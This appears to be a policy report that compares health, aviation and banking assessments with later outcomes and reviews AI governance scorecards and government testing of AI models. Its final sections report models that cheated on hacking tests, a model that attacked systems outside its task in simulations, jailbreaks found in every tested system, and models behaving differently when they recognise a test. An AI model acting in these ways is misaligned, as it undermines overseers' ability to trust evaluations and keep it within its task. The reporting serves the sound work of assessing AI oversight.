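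The researchers deleted the names of the firms so that nobody could punish them for their answers. That was a reasonable protection for research subjects, but it would make less sense in an official review, where a supervisor would want to know which firms had offered to break the law. Assessors who wanted to use the method would need the assessed country's permission to deceive its firms, and they would have to keep the timing secret from the officials whose work they were grading. (A later section considers tests of this kind for AI regulators.)

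## Whether grades in health, aviation and banking predicted later events

Researchers can compare countries' grades in public health, aviation and banking with later deaths, accidents and bank finances, whereas field experiments cannot show whether countries with good grades suffer less harm from money laundering.

### Two health scores and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2016 to assess how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It is voluntary and works much like a mutual evaluation. A country's own experts grade it first, and then a team of outside specialists and peers from other countries visits, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries. The JEE has 49 indicators, each scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).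 The average score was 2.7 across the 96 countries in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024).

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and its partners, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 using public information, without country visits. Five of its six categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers broader conditions such as effective government, inequality and public trust.

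The first GHS Index came out in October 2019, just before the pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020, found that the two scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.82). But countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per person, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. Lee and colleagues give the example of the United States, which scored 82% on the JEE and had four times as many deaths per person as Bangladesh, which scored 46%.

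Comparisons like this are misleading because well-prepared countries report a larger share of their deaths and tend to have older populations. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. The table applies these two percentages to two invented countries. In both, the virus infects one person in ten and kills 5% of infected people aged 65 or over and 0.1% of younger ones.

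| | Older, well-prepared country | Younger, badly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per million people | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 3% |
| Actual deaths per million | 1,080 | 247 |
| Share of deaths reported | 75% | 9% |
| Reported deaths per million | 810 | 22 |

The well-prepared country reports about 36 times as many deaths per person, although people of the same age face the same danger in both countries. A researcher who corrected only for differences in counting would still find more than four times as many deaths there.

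The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, which differ less in age and record-keeping than countries worldwide. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths per person (−0.55). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the puzzling link between higher scores and worse outcomes to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in developed countries.

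### What remains after the corrections

Two large studies corrected for both under-reporting and age, but their results conflict. They are *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) and *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023). A third, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), covers only countries with complete monthly death records. The 2023 and 2026 studies use excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, which include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths.

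| Study | Sample | Outcome | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 countries, January 2020 to September 2021 | Estimated infections per person, and deaths per infection | Age, income, population density, body weight, smoking and others | No meaningful link with either score |
| Ledesma and colleagues (2023) | 183 countries, 2020–2021 | Estimated excess deaths | Age and income | Fewer deaths where the GHS Index was higher |
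| Jang and colleagues | 59 countries, 2020–2024 | Excess deaths, from death records | Separate analysis of advanced and emerging economies | Fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 where the GHS Index was higher, but mostly no significant link within either group |

In the 2023 study, Ledesma and colleagues divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. Countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths before this adjustment (a correlation of 0.11, which could be chance) and fewer after it (−0.39). Among countries with the same income, a score ten points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.42 lower, a sizeable difference given the world average of 1.79.

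This result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used those of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, but the link disappeared when they substituted estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that these alternatives rely more on reported deaths, which would hide a real benefit of preparedness. But the researcher Ariel Karlinsky argues in *IHME critique* that IHME had very little actual data and that some of its estimates were far outside anything known. *The Lancet* later published a letter by Karlinsky and colleagues along with four other letters, according to the blog post *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023).

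IHME also used a statistical model to estimate deaths in countries without good records. If the model assumes that poorer countries with weaker health systems missed more deaths, some of the link with preparedness could come from that assumption. Some of the 2023 study's authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which gave them an interest in the index doing well. The choice of data cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME estimates and found no link.

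The death records that Jang and colleagues used avoid most of this uncertainty, but they come mainly from richer countries. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, and the emerging ones had more excess deaths in the first two years. Wealth may therefore explain most of the apparent benefit of a high score. But with only 59 countries split into two groups, a modest real effect would be easy to miss.

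The risk environment category predicted deaths best, although it has little to do with planning for epidemics. In the 2023 study its correlation with age-adjusted deaths was −0.59, and it was the only category whose correlation held across all three sets of death estimates. Bollyky and colleagues similarly found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. The United States had the highest GHS score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study had lower age-adjusted excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame a fragmented response, with different policies in different states and mixed messages to the public. PHCC, a New Zealand centre for public health communication, notes that the JEE has no risk environment category. PHCC's own research supports the GHS Index as a predictor for non-island countries.

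Countries with higher GHS scores probably had fewer deaths among people of the same age, but nobody has convincingly separated the effect of their preparations from the effects of wealth and competent government. The evidence for the JEE is weaker.

### Familiar diseases and a new one

Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores were a better guide to deaths from already known infectious diseases than to deaths from COVID-19. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared the scores of 91 countries with infectious disease deaths in 2019 and with COVID-19 deaths. Each additional percentage point on the JEE was associated with roughly 3% fewer deaths in 2019, after adjustment for age, income, access to health care, democracy and tourism. Higher scores were associated with more COVID-19 deaths after three months, but had no significant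 association with them after six or twelve.

Lee and colleagues also found fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia in countries with higher JEE scores, but no significant link with new HIV infections. They did not adjust for income, so this evidence is weaker. The GHS Index shows a similar pattern. PHCC reports that, before the pandemic, the proportion of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for every additional ten points on the index.

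Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. When measles breaks out, health workers have a test, a vaccine and a routine, so a country with good laboratories and surveillance can act at once. At first, COVID-19 had no vaccine and far too few tests. By April 2020 the United States had carried out almost 4 million tests and Nigeria fewer than 7,000. The JEE records whether a country has laboratories but gives little weight to how quickly they could expand. It mainly assesses whether policies and systems exist, because their quality is harder to demonstrate. This makes it closer to the FATF's technical compliance grade than to its effectiveness grade.

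The difference between old and new diseases is probably smaller than it appears in these figures. Jain and colleagues used reported COVID-19 deaths and could adjust for differences in testing only in the twelve-month analysis. Under-reporting may therefore have hidden some benefit of a high score.

### Aviation audits and accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how governments supervise flying since 1999 and has covered 187 of its 193 members. Its auditors work through a list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) gives the formula for the resulting score, called "effective implementation":

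Effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that satisfies 560 of 700 applicable ICAO questions scores 80%. The score covers both laws and practice. Five of its eight parts concern legislation, regulations, institutions, staff and technical guidance, and the other three concern licensing, inspection and the correction of safety problems. ICAO also combines those three into a separate implementation score.

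Countries score higher on rules than on results in ICAO's aviation safety audits, as they do in the FATF's grades. Between 2014 and 2024, the world averages for the five parts of the audit on laws and resources rose by 9.6 points, compared with about 3.7 points for the three on implementation. In ICAO's Western and Central African region, countries averaged 83% on legislation in 2024 but 36% on resolving safety problems.

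Researchers can compare these scores with accidents. According to an ICAO report on audits up to 2010, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". ICAO's 2025 report compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number that would have occurred if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest 1975–1999 level as traffic grew. The actual number is now far lower. ICAO attributes this partly to its audits, along with better technology and other safety measures. A worldwide trend doesn't show how much each contributed, because aircraft improved everywhere during the same years.

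Wealth could explain much of the correlation between audit scores and accident rates across countries. A rich government can afford enough inspectors, while its airlines buy newer aircraft and its airports install better equipment. Accidents would therefore be rarer there even if the inspectors did nothing useful. ICAO's comparison over time does not adjust for income. The correlation is only suggestive until someone compares countries with similar incomes and traffic but different audit scores, and checks whether the implementation score predicts accidents better than the legislation score.

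Testing whether a country's aviation grades predicted its accidents would require many years of data. The world had 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, according to Airline Ratings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (2025). At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would have an accident about once every four years. A country twice as dangerous would have one about every two years, but over a short period it could easily have fewer accidents by chance.

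Even regional accident rates can vary widely from year to year. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Measures of Safety* reports that thirteen Middle Eastern countries averaged 70% on ICAO's audits, compared with 62% worldwide. Elsewhere, the foundation reports that the region's accident rate fell from 11.78 per million flights in 2009 to 2.13 in 2012, close to the world average. But the 2012 rate is based on two accidents, and a third would have raised it to about 3.2.

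Audit scores also change over time, so a score from several years ago may be a poor guide to a country's present supervision. Of 89 repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, 50 produced a higher score and 39 a lower one, by an average of 15 points. ICAO also warns in *Safety Audit Results* that a serious concern about a government's oversight does not necessarily mean that its airlines are unsafe.

### Bank supervision and bank soundness

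A committee of central banks and regulators wrote the Basel Core Principles, a minimum standard for bank supervision. Teams from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank grade countries on each principle. *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) compared these grades with the condition of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries.

They measured soundness with the Z-score, which estimates how large a shock a bank could survive:

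Z-score = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1% on its assets in a normal year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and has capital worth 9% of its assets. Its Z-score is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, which means its return would have to fall five standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the score would be 2.

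Neither the overall grade nor the grades for individual groups of principles had a robust link with banks' Z-scores. There was also no link with a Z-score calculated for each country's whole banking system. In the World Bank version of the paper, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache wrote that the results "cast doubt on the usefulness" of the principles in keeping banks sound.

An earlier study, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), had found one exception. Banks had better financial strength ratings from the agency Moody's in countries that complied with the principles on information, even after adjustment for the quality of institutions, economic conditions and the government's own credit rating. The other principles had no robust effect. Demirgüç-Kunt explains in a World Bank blog post that the information principle requires banks to keep records that give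 supervisors a true picture of their finances and to publish regular accounts.

The 2008 study found broadly similar results with Z-scores, but the 2011 study did not confirm them, so the exception is uncertain. Moody's analysts might also prefer banks that disclose more, because such banks are easier to rate.

The measures of bank soundness in these studies have a weakness similar to that of reported COVID-19 deaths, so the studies do not show that supervision is useless. A bank's Z-score is calculated from its own accounts. Where supervision is poor, a bank can hide bad loans for years and report steady profits, which gives it a high Z-score until the losses come out. Strict supervisors would force it to admit the losses, making it look riskier. Comparing the grades with actual bank failures would avoid some of this problem, but failures are rare and often cluster in crises, so a few bad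 years could largely determine the result.

### When a score predicts events, and how far AI qualifies

Researchers can test whether a score works when failures are frequent and countable. Infectious diseases kill people every year in every country, so researchers can test a health score without waiting for a pandemic. Air accidents are easy to count, but they are too rare for a small country to be judged by them.

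Frontier AI meets this condition only in part. Minor failures are common, such as when a user persuades a model to ignore its safeguards, but countries have no shared way to count them. Most countries in the World Internet Conference's comparison also lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents. A country that built a good reporting system would at first seem to have more incidents than its neighbours, in the same way that well-prepared countries seemed to have more COVID-19 deaths. Reviewers would need an estimate of how many incidents each country misses, or a count from a source independent of its government.

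A score also needs to measure things that are known to prevent the failure. This is the most likely reason why JEE scores predicted outcomes better for familiar diseases, although the poor COVID-19 data make the comparison uncertain. For AI, the causal path is fairly clear when a testing institute finds a particular weakness, the developer repairs it and the institute confirms the repair, but much less clear for dangers that nobody has seen yet. An AI score would therefore probably predict how a country handles recurring faults better than how it would handle a new kind of emergency. In such an emergency, public trust and a competent government might matter more than the size of the testing institute, as they seem to have in the pandemic.

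There is little evidence that on-site verification improves prediction. The JEE includes a visit and the GHS Index does not, yet their scores largely agree, and Bollyky and colleagues found that neither predicted COVID-19 results. One reason may be that visiting a laboratory to confirm that it exists adds little to what public documents show. ICAO uses visits more selectively, checking corrections to laws and written procedures from its headquarters but requiring an on-site check for questions that documents cannot answer, such as whether inspectors do their inspections. This is sensible, but it does not prove that the answers predict accidents.

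None of the five main sets of commitments on frontier AI provides for foreign assessors to examine a national regulator. Governments could agree to such visits, which is easier than finding a way to count rare harms or discovering what prevents them. A visit would be most useful if assessors chose several models themselves, read the institute's test results for each, and asked the developers what they had changed before release.

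## What existing scorecards of AI governance measure

Without such visits, researchers who compare countries or companies have to rely mainly on published documents, such as laws, official announcements and company policies. Several groups have used these documents to grade governments or AI developers. Their scorecards are good for finding missing rules. They also contain some evidence of what authorities do, but very little about what changes as a result.

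### Twenty-four countries and 130 conditions

The most detailed of these country comparisons is probably the readiness assessment that the World Internet Conference published in November 2026. Researchers at Beijing institutions wrote it, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of its three leaders. It covers 13 high-income countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

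The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions: institutions, technical evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These contain 22 indicators, which are broken down into 130 yes-or-no conditions. One condition is that the law requires someone to report AI incidents. Another is that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Rules have to mention AI specifically, so a general cybersecurity law doesn't count. For laws and institutions, the researchers recorded what was in place on 31 August 2026. They counted actions, such as penalties and emergency exercises, that took place between January 2024 and that date.

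Each indicator has its own requirements for five tiers, from S (the best) to D, and a country gets the highest tier whose requirements it meets. The researchers describe countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
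| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About one-third |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About one-quarter |
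| Controls on deployment | About one-fifth |

Countries appear to be much better at setting standards than at collecting incident reports. Part of the difference arises because the standards test mostly covers paperwork, while the incidents test also covers practice. For Tier A on standards, a country needs a national AI standard (which can be an international one adopted unchanged), participating membership of the international committee on AI standards, and one further item, such as a published work plan. For Tier A on incidents, it needs a reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and an official public record of a specific incident that an authority received or dealt with. A country that handles all its incident reports in confidence would fail the incidents test, so the true share with working systems may be higher than a quarter.

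The researchers warned against ranking countries and did not add up the tiers into a score for each one. They chose the 24 countries partly because public information about them was available, so the results may be too favourable if applied to countries that publish less.

### How the tiers treat AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Indicator 5.3, which covers agents, has six conditions. The table marks each one as law, output or outcome, with official guidance counted as law.

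| Condition | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An official document sets requirements specifically for agents | Law | The document only has to exist |
| 2. Official documents restrict agents' identification, permissions or use of tools | Law | The same applies |
| 3. Official documents require human oversight, takeover or prior approval for high-risk operations | Law | Nobody checks whether a human does the overseeing |
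| 4. The law distinguishes the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users | Law | It concerns how the law is written |
| 5. Companies or other domestic bodies publish agents' activity logs or explain how to trace what agents did | Outcome, at most | It concerns conduct outside government, but a single technical description may be enough, whether or not a rule prompted it |
| 6. Since 2024, an authority has issued a warning, investigated or required a correction for a specific agent product | Output | It is the authority's own work |

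A country reaches Tier B by meeting the first condition alone. Tier A also requires either the second or the third, plus the sixth, "regulatory action". Tier S requires every condition except the fourth. Without a document specifically about agents, a country can reach Tier C at most, which requires the third, fourth or fifth condition.

Suppose one country issues official guidance telling developers to limit the tools an agent can use, and its cybersecurity agency posts a single warning about a popular coding agent. That is enough for Tier A, even if the developer ignored the warning. A second country has no official document about agents, but its consumer authority learns that a travel-booking agent has been spending customers' money without asking. The authority orders the company to add a confirmation step, then tests the agent again to check that the step works. Customers in the second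 country are better protected, but if this were its only action, the country would be in Tier D.

The assessment is still more informative than a list of statutes because it counts regulatory action and treats adopting a law as different from implementing it. About a third of the 24 countries had both rules and at least one public action on a specific agent product. But a warning counts as much as an order to correct a fault, and one action in 32 months counts as much as fifty.

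A few of the other 130 conditions come closer to measuring results. One, under incident response, is a record that a system had recovered or that someone had verified that a fault was fixed. But a country can reach Tier S without it if it has arrangements for its agencies to coordinate in an emergency. Another condition, which Tier S does require, is that public bodies acted on auditors' criticisms of how the government governs or uses AI. That condition covers only the government's own conduct.

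### Legal force in twenty jurisdictions

The tiers for agents do not distinguish binding regulations from official advice. Schwab and colleagues recorded this distinction in their August 2026 mapping of twenty middle-power jurisdictions. They divided each law, guideline and strategy into provisions and coded what each provision requires, of whom, and with what legal force. From this coding, they found that jurisdictions with provisions on most of the important topics had put few of them into binding law.

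The coding also showed that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions are in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least. Prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for misuse before they can enforce them.

A scorecard that only counts the topics covered can hide how thin the coverage is. Eleven jurisdictions would get full marks on such a scorecard because they have at least one provision in each of the four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, but only five have more than one provision in every area.

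Schwab and colleagues also treated missing rules more carefully. They recorded a confirmed absence as a finding and asked outside contributors to help verify the results for individual jurisdictions. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, a "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. The mapping is therefore the better guide to whether a rule exists and binds anyone. It is less informative about practice, because a duty that an authority enforces every week gets the same code as one it has never enforced.

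### A panel's grades for nine companies

Several other scorecards grade AI companies directly. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded each company in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

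The grades look more precise than they are. On the Future of Life Institute's numerical scale, C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28. xAI scored 0.65 and would have passed with 0.7. Each panellist chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the panellists agreed about a company. FATF assessors, by contrast, must publish the weight they give each sector and their reasons.

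Cooperation with the institute may also affect the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. They took the four lowest places. A company that did not answer gave the panel less evidence of any good practices it keeps private, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

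Another dispute is whether the standard is fair to Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledges that it scores companies on norms such as self-governance, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. The 2026 edition attributes the ratings of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety, so a company's grade can partly reflect what its government requires.

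Reviewers could not safely use the grades of a country's companies to grade its regulator. Mistral, a French company, came last, although the EU has some of the strictest AI laws. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models, so Mistral's rank does not show that those laws have failed.

The Future of Life Institute has some interest in finding that voluntary safety measures are inadequate, because in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Its use of outside experts reduces this problem, although the institute chose them and supplied their evidence.

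### Checking companies against their promises

Other researchers score companies against their own commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight commitments that the US government obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. It divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and uses evidence from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

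Several of the results depend on how Wang and colleagues handled doubtful cases. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the 16 did not develop audio or image models and mostly got full marks because the promise did not apply to them. The others averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also deliberately gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

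Some companies judged their own compliance more generously. Meta thought it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not public. Salesforce cited its payments to outsiders who report security flaws, but it got no credit because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

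The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. The paper reports an average of 17% for this commitment in its summary and 23% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets no points in the text but full marks in the tables. A low score is also hard to interpret here because companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and a detailed account could help an attacker.

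Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did. A company that tested its models before 2023 still gets the point for testing. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment made a difference.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to track, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four companies later joined the original sixteen. In 2025, twelve had published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai, both signatories, still had no full framework in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged them to publish one.

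Two groups have graded how well signatories did. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, gave none of the original 16 more than a B- and gave six an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the standard exceeds what any developer has promised.

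The table sets three of these scorecards side by side for nine companies.

| Company | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 83% | 33% |
| Google (DeepMind) | C | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 67% | 21% |
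| Microsoft | Not graded | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 67% | 18% |
| Cohere | Not graded | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | F | Did not sign | 16% |
| Mistral | F | Did not sign | No framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three scorecards, but the rankings of the other companies vary. Google is well ahead of Meta on two and just behind it on the third. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only what a framework commits the company to do, and that Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also give credit for safety research and for reports on individual models. The percentages depend heavily on the standard. OpenAI could satisfy most of the White House indicators with one piece of public evidence each, but got only a third of the marks when judged against the risk management of an aircraft maker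 or a nuclear operator.

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. G42 came third with 24%. They disclosed SaferAI's role, and the score may well be fair, but a review of states would need a rule for assessors who had advised the government they were grading.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached certain dangers. If reviewers checked only whether a company kept its current promises, the company could improve its record by promising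 less. California's law on frontier AI may strengthen this incentive, since it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

### The strengths and blind spots of document scoring

Document scoring can cover many countries because it doesn't require visits or government consent. The FATF takes up to 18 months to evaluate one country, whereas the World Internet Conference's researchers covered 24 in a single report. Document scoring should also be much cheaper, since a small team can do most of it from their desks.

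Scoring based on documents is also fairly easy to check and repeat. The World Internet Conference's report gives the conditions for its tiers, and Wang and colleagues published a reason and a source for each of their 480 scores. A government or company that disagrees can point to a document the researchers missed. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that they can track changes in frameworks, which are revised often. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version they had scored.

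Two people can read the same document differently. Two researchers on the White House study scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them. About half of all the scores were positive, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, which makes the 76% less impressive. Vague promises caused many of the disagreements, so clearer commitments would probably make the scores more consistent.

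Unpublished practice is harder to assess. Suppose a testing institute finds a dangerous flaw, tells the developer in confidence, and confirms the repair before release. A good oversight regime should do this, but a researcher who relies on public documents would find nothing to count. The FATF also marks a country down when evidence is missing, but only after its government has had a chance to submit files and answer questions. Questionnaires like the Future of Life Institute's fill part of this gap for companies that choose to answer.

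The gap may also distort comparisons between rich and poor countries. The World Internet Conference's researchers found higher overall readiness in high-income countries, but also noted that countries differ in how much they publish. Some of the apparent difference in readiness could therefore come from differences in websites and record-keeping.

Scorecards make the opposite error when they credit a rule that nobody applies. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks at face value, so broken promises of this kind did not lower a score. They also could not judge quality, so a company could score well for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold was too high to stop any model. For countries, the World Internet Conference's conditions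 on regulatory action help identify some unused rules, but a government can satisfy many of these conditions with a single public example.

Scorecards can agree and still contain these errors, because they use much of the same public material and some of the same people. Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of the World Internet Conference's assessment, also sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel. Two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the frameworks contributed to the World Internet Conference's report.

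Peer reviewers could still use such scorecards to prepare for a visit, much as FATF assessors study a country's laws before they travel. The reviewers could then spend most of their time with the authorities on rules that the scorecard shows no record of anyone using, and on actions whose effects nobody had checked.

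## What tests, incidents and enforcement reveal about AI oversight

Even without such visits, assessors could draw on some public evidence of how AI oversight works in practice. Government institutes publish test results, companies disclose incidents, and the European Commission has started to use its powers over AI developers. Most of this evidence describes models, so assessors would have to work out what it implies about the authorities.

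### Safeguards in government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of testing and summarised the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's testers posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that make a model answer many kinds of request its developer has forbidden. They found one for every system they tested.

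Some systems were much harder to break than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, using a weakness that was already public. Experts needed more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later, and they had to invent a new technique. This is encouraging, but it compares only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found much less progress for other kinds of misuse, and less for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

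More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public competition to attack AI agents, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted the attacks. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. If that is right, oversight could improve protection, because a regulator can press a developer to do more.

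The tests show that the UK has an institute able to find serious weaknesses, which is an output, but they show much less about the outcome. Although UK AISI helps developers repair what it finds, its summary omits the models' names and isn't meant to compare developers. Readers therefore can't trace a weakness from discovery to repair, and foreign assessors would need to see the institute's own files to do so.

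By late November 2026 the institute had not listed a second Trends Report, but it had published tests of individual models. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers ran the model through simulated hacking exercises before OpenAI released it, with some safeguards turned off. The model attacked systems outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This test was more useful to assessors than the anonymous ones because they could ask OpenAI what it changed before the release.

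Tests also go out of date. In 2025, the models UK AISI tested mostly failed all but the easiest of the first three stages of a simulated network attack. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest exercise of this type the institute had built. Without a harder one, the institute would soon be unable to tell which leading model was most dangerous. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in real use, which makes test results less reliable in general.

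### Whether two institutes would agree

Peer reviewers could rely on a national institute's results only if another competent institute would get similar ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) is a group of public testing bodies that has run joint tests to learn why results differ.

In the first joint test, in November 2024, members tested a model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The second, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) held in February 2025, examined whether the language of a test affects its results and how well AI models grade answers compared with people. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission, according to UK AISI. The organisers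 were more interested in methods than in scores, so the third exercise is a poor guide to how far apart two institutes' scores would normally be.

UK AISI's experiments give some idea of how large the difference could be. When its researchers improved one model's instructions and tools without changing the model itself, the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's 2026 work, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, shows that letting agents use more computing power also changes their measured ability.

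Suppose several governments agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks. One country's institute tests a model with basic tools and measures 46%. Another tests the same model with better tools and measures 55%. Only the second country would require the safeguards, although both followed the rule. Assessors who compared the two countries' records would think the second had a stricter regulator, when it had only tested the model with better tools.

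Models may also cause errors by cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its hacking tests. An institute that counts an answer obtained by cheating as a success would overestimate the model's skill, so assessors should ask whether anyone reads the records of what the model did.

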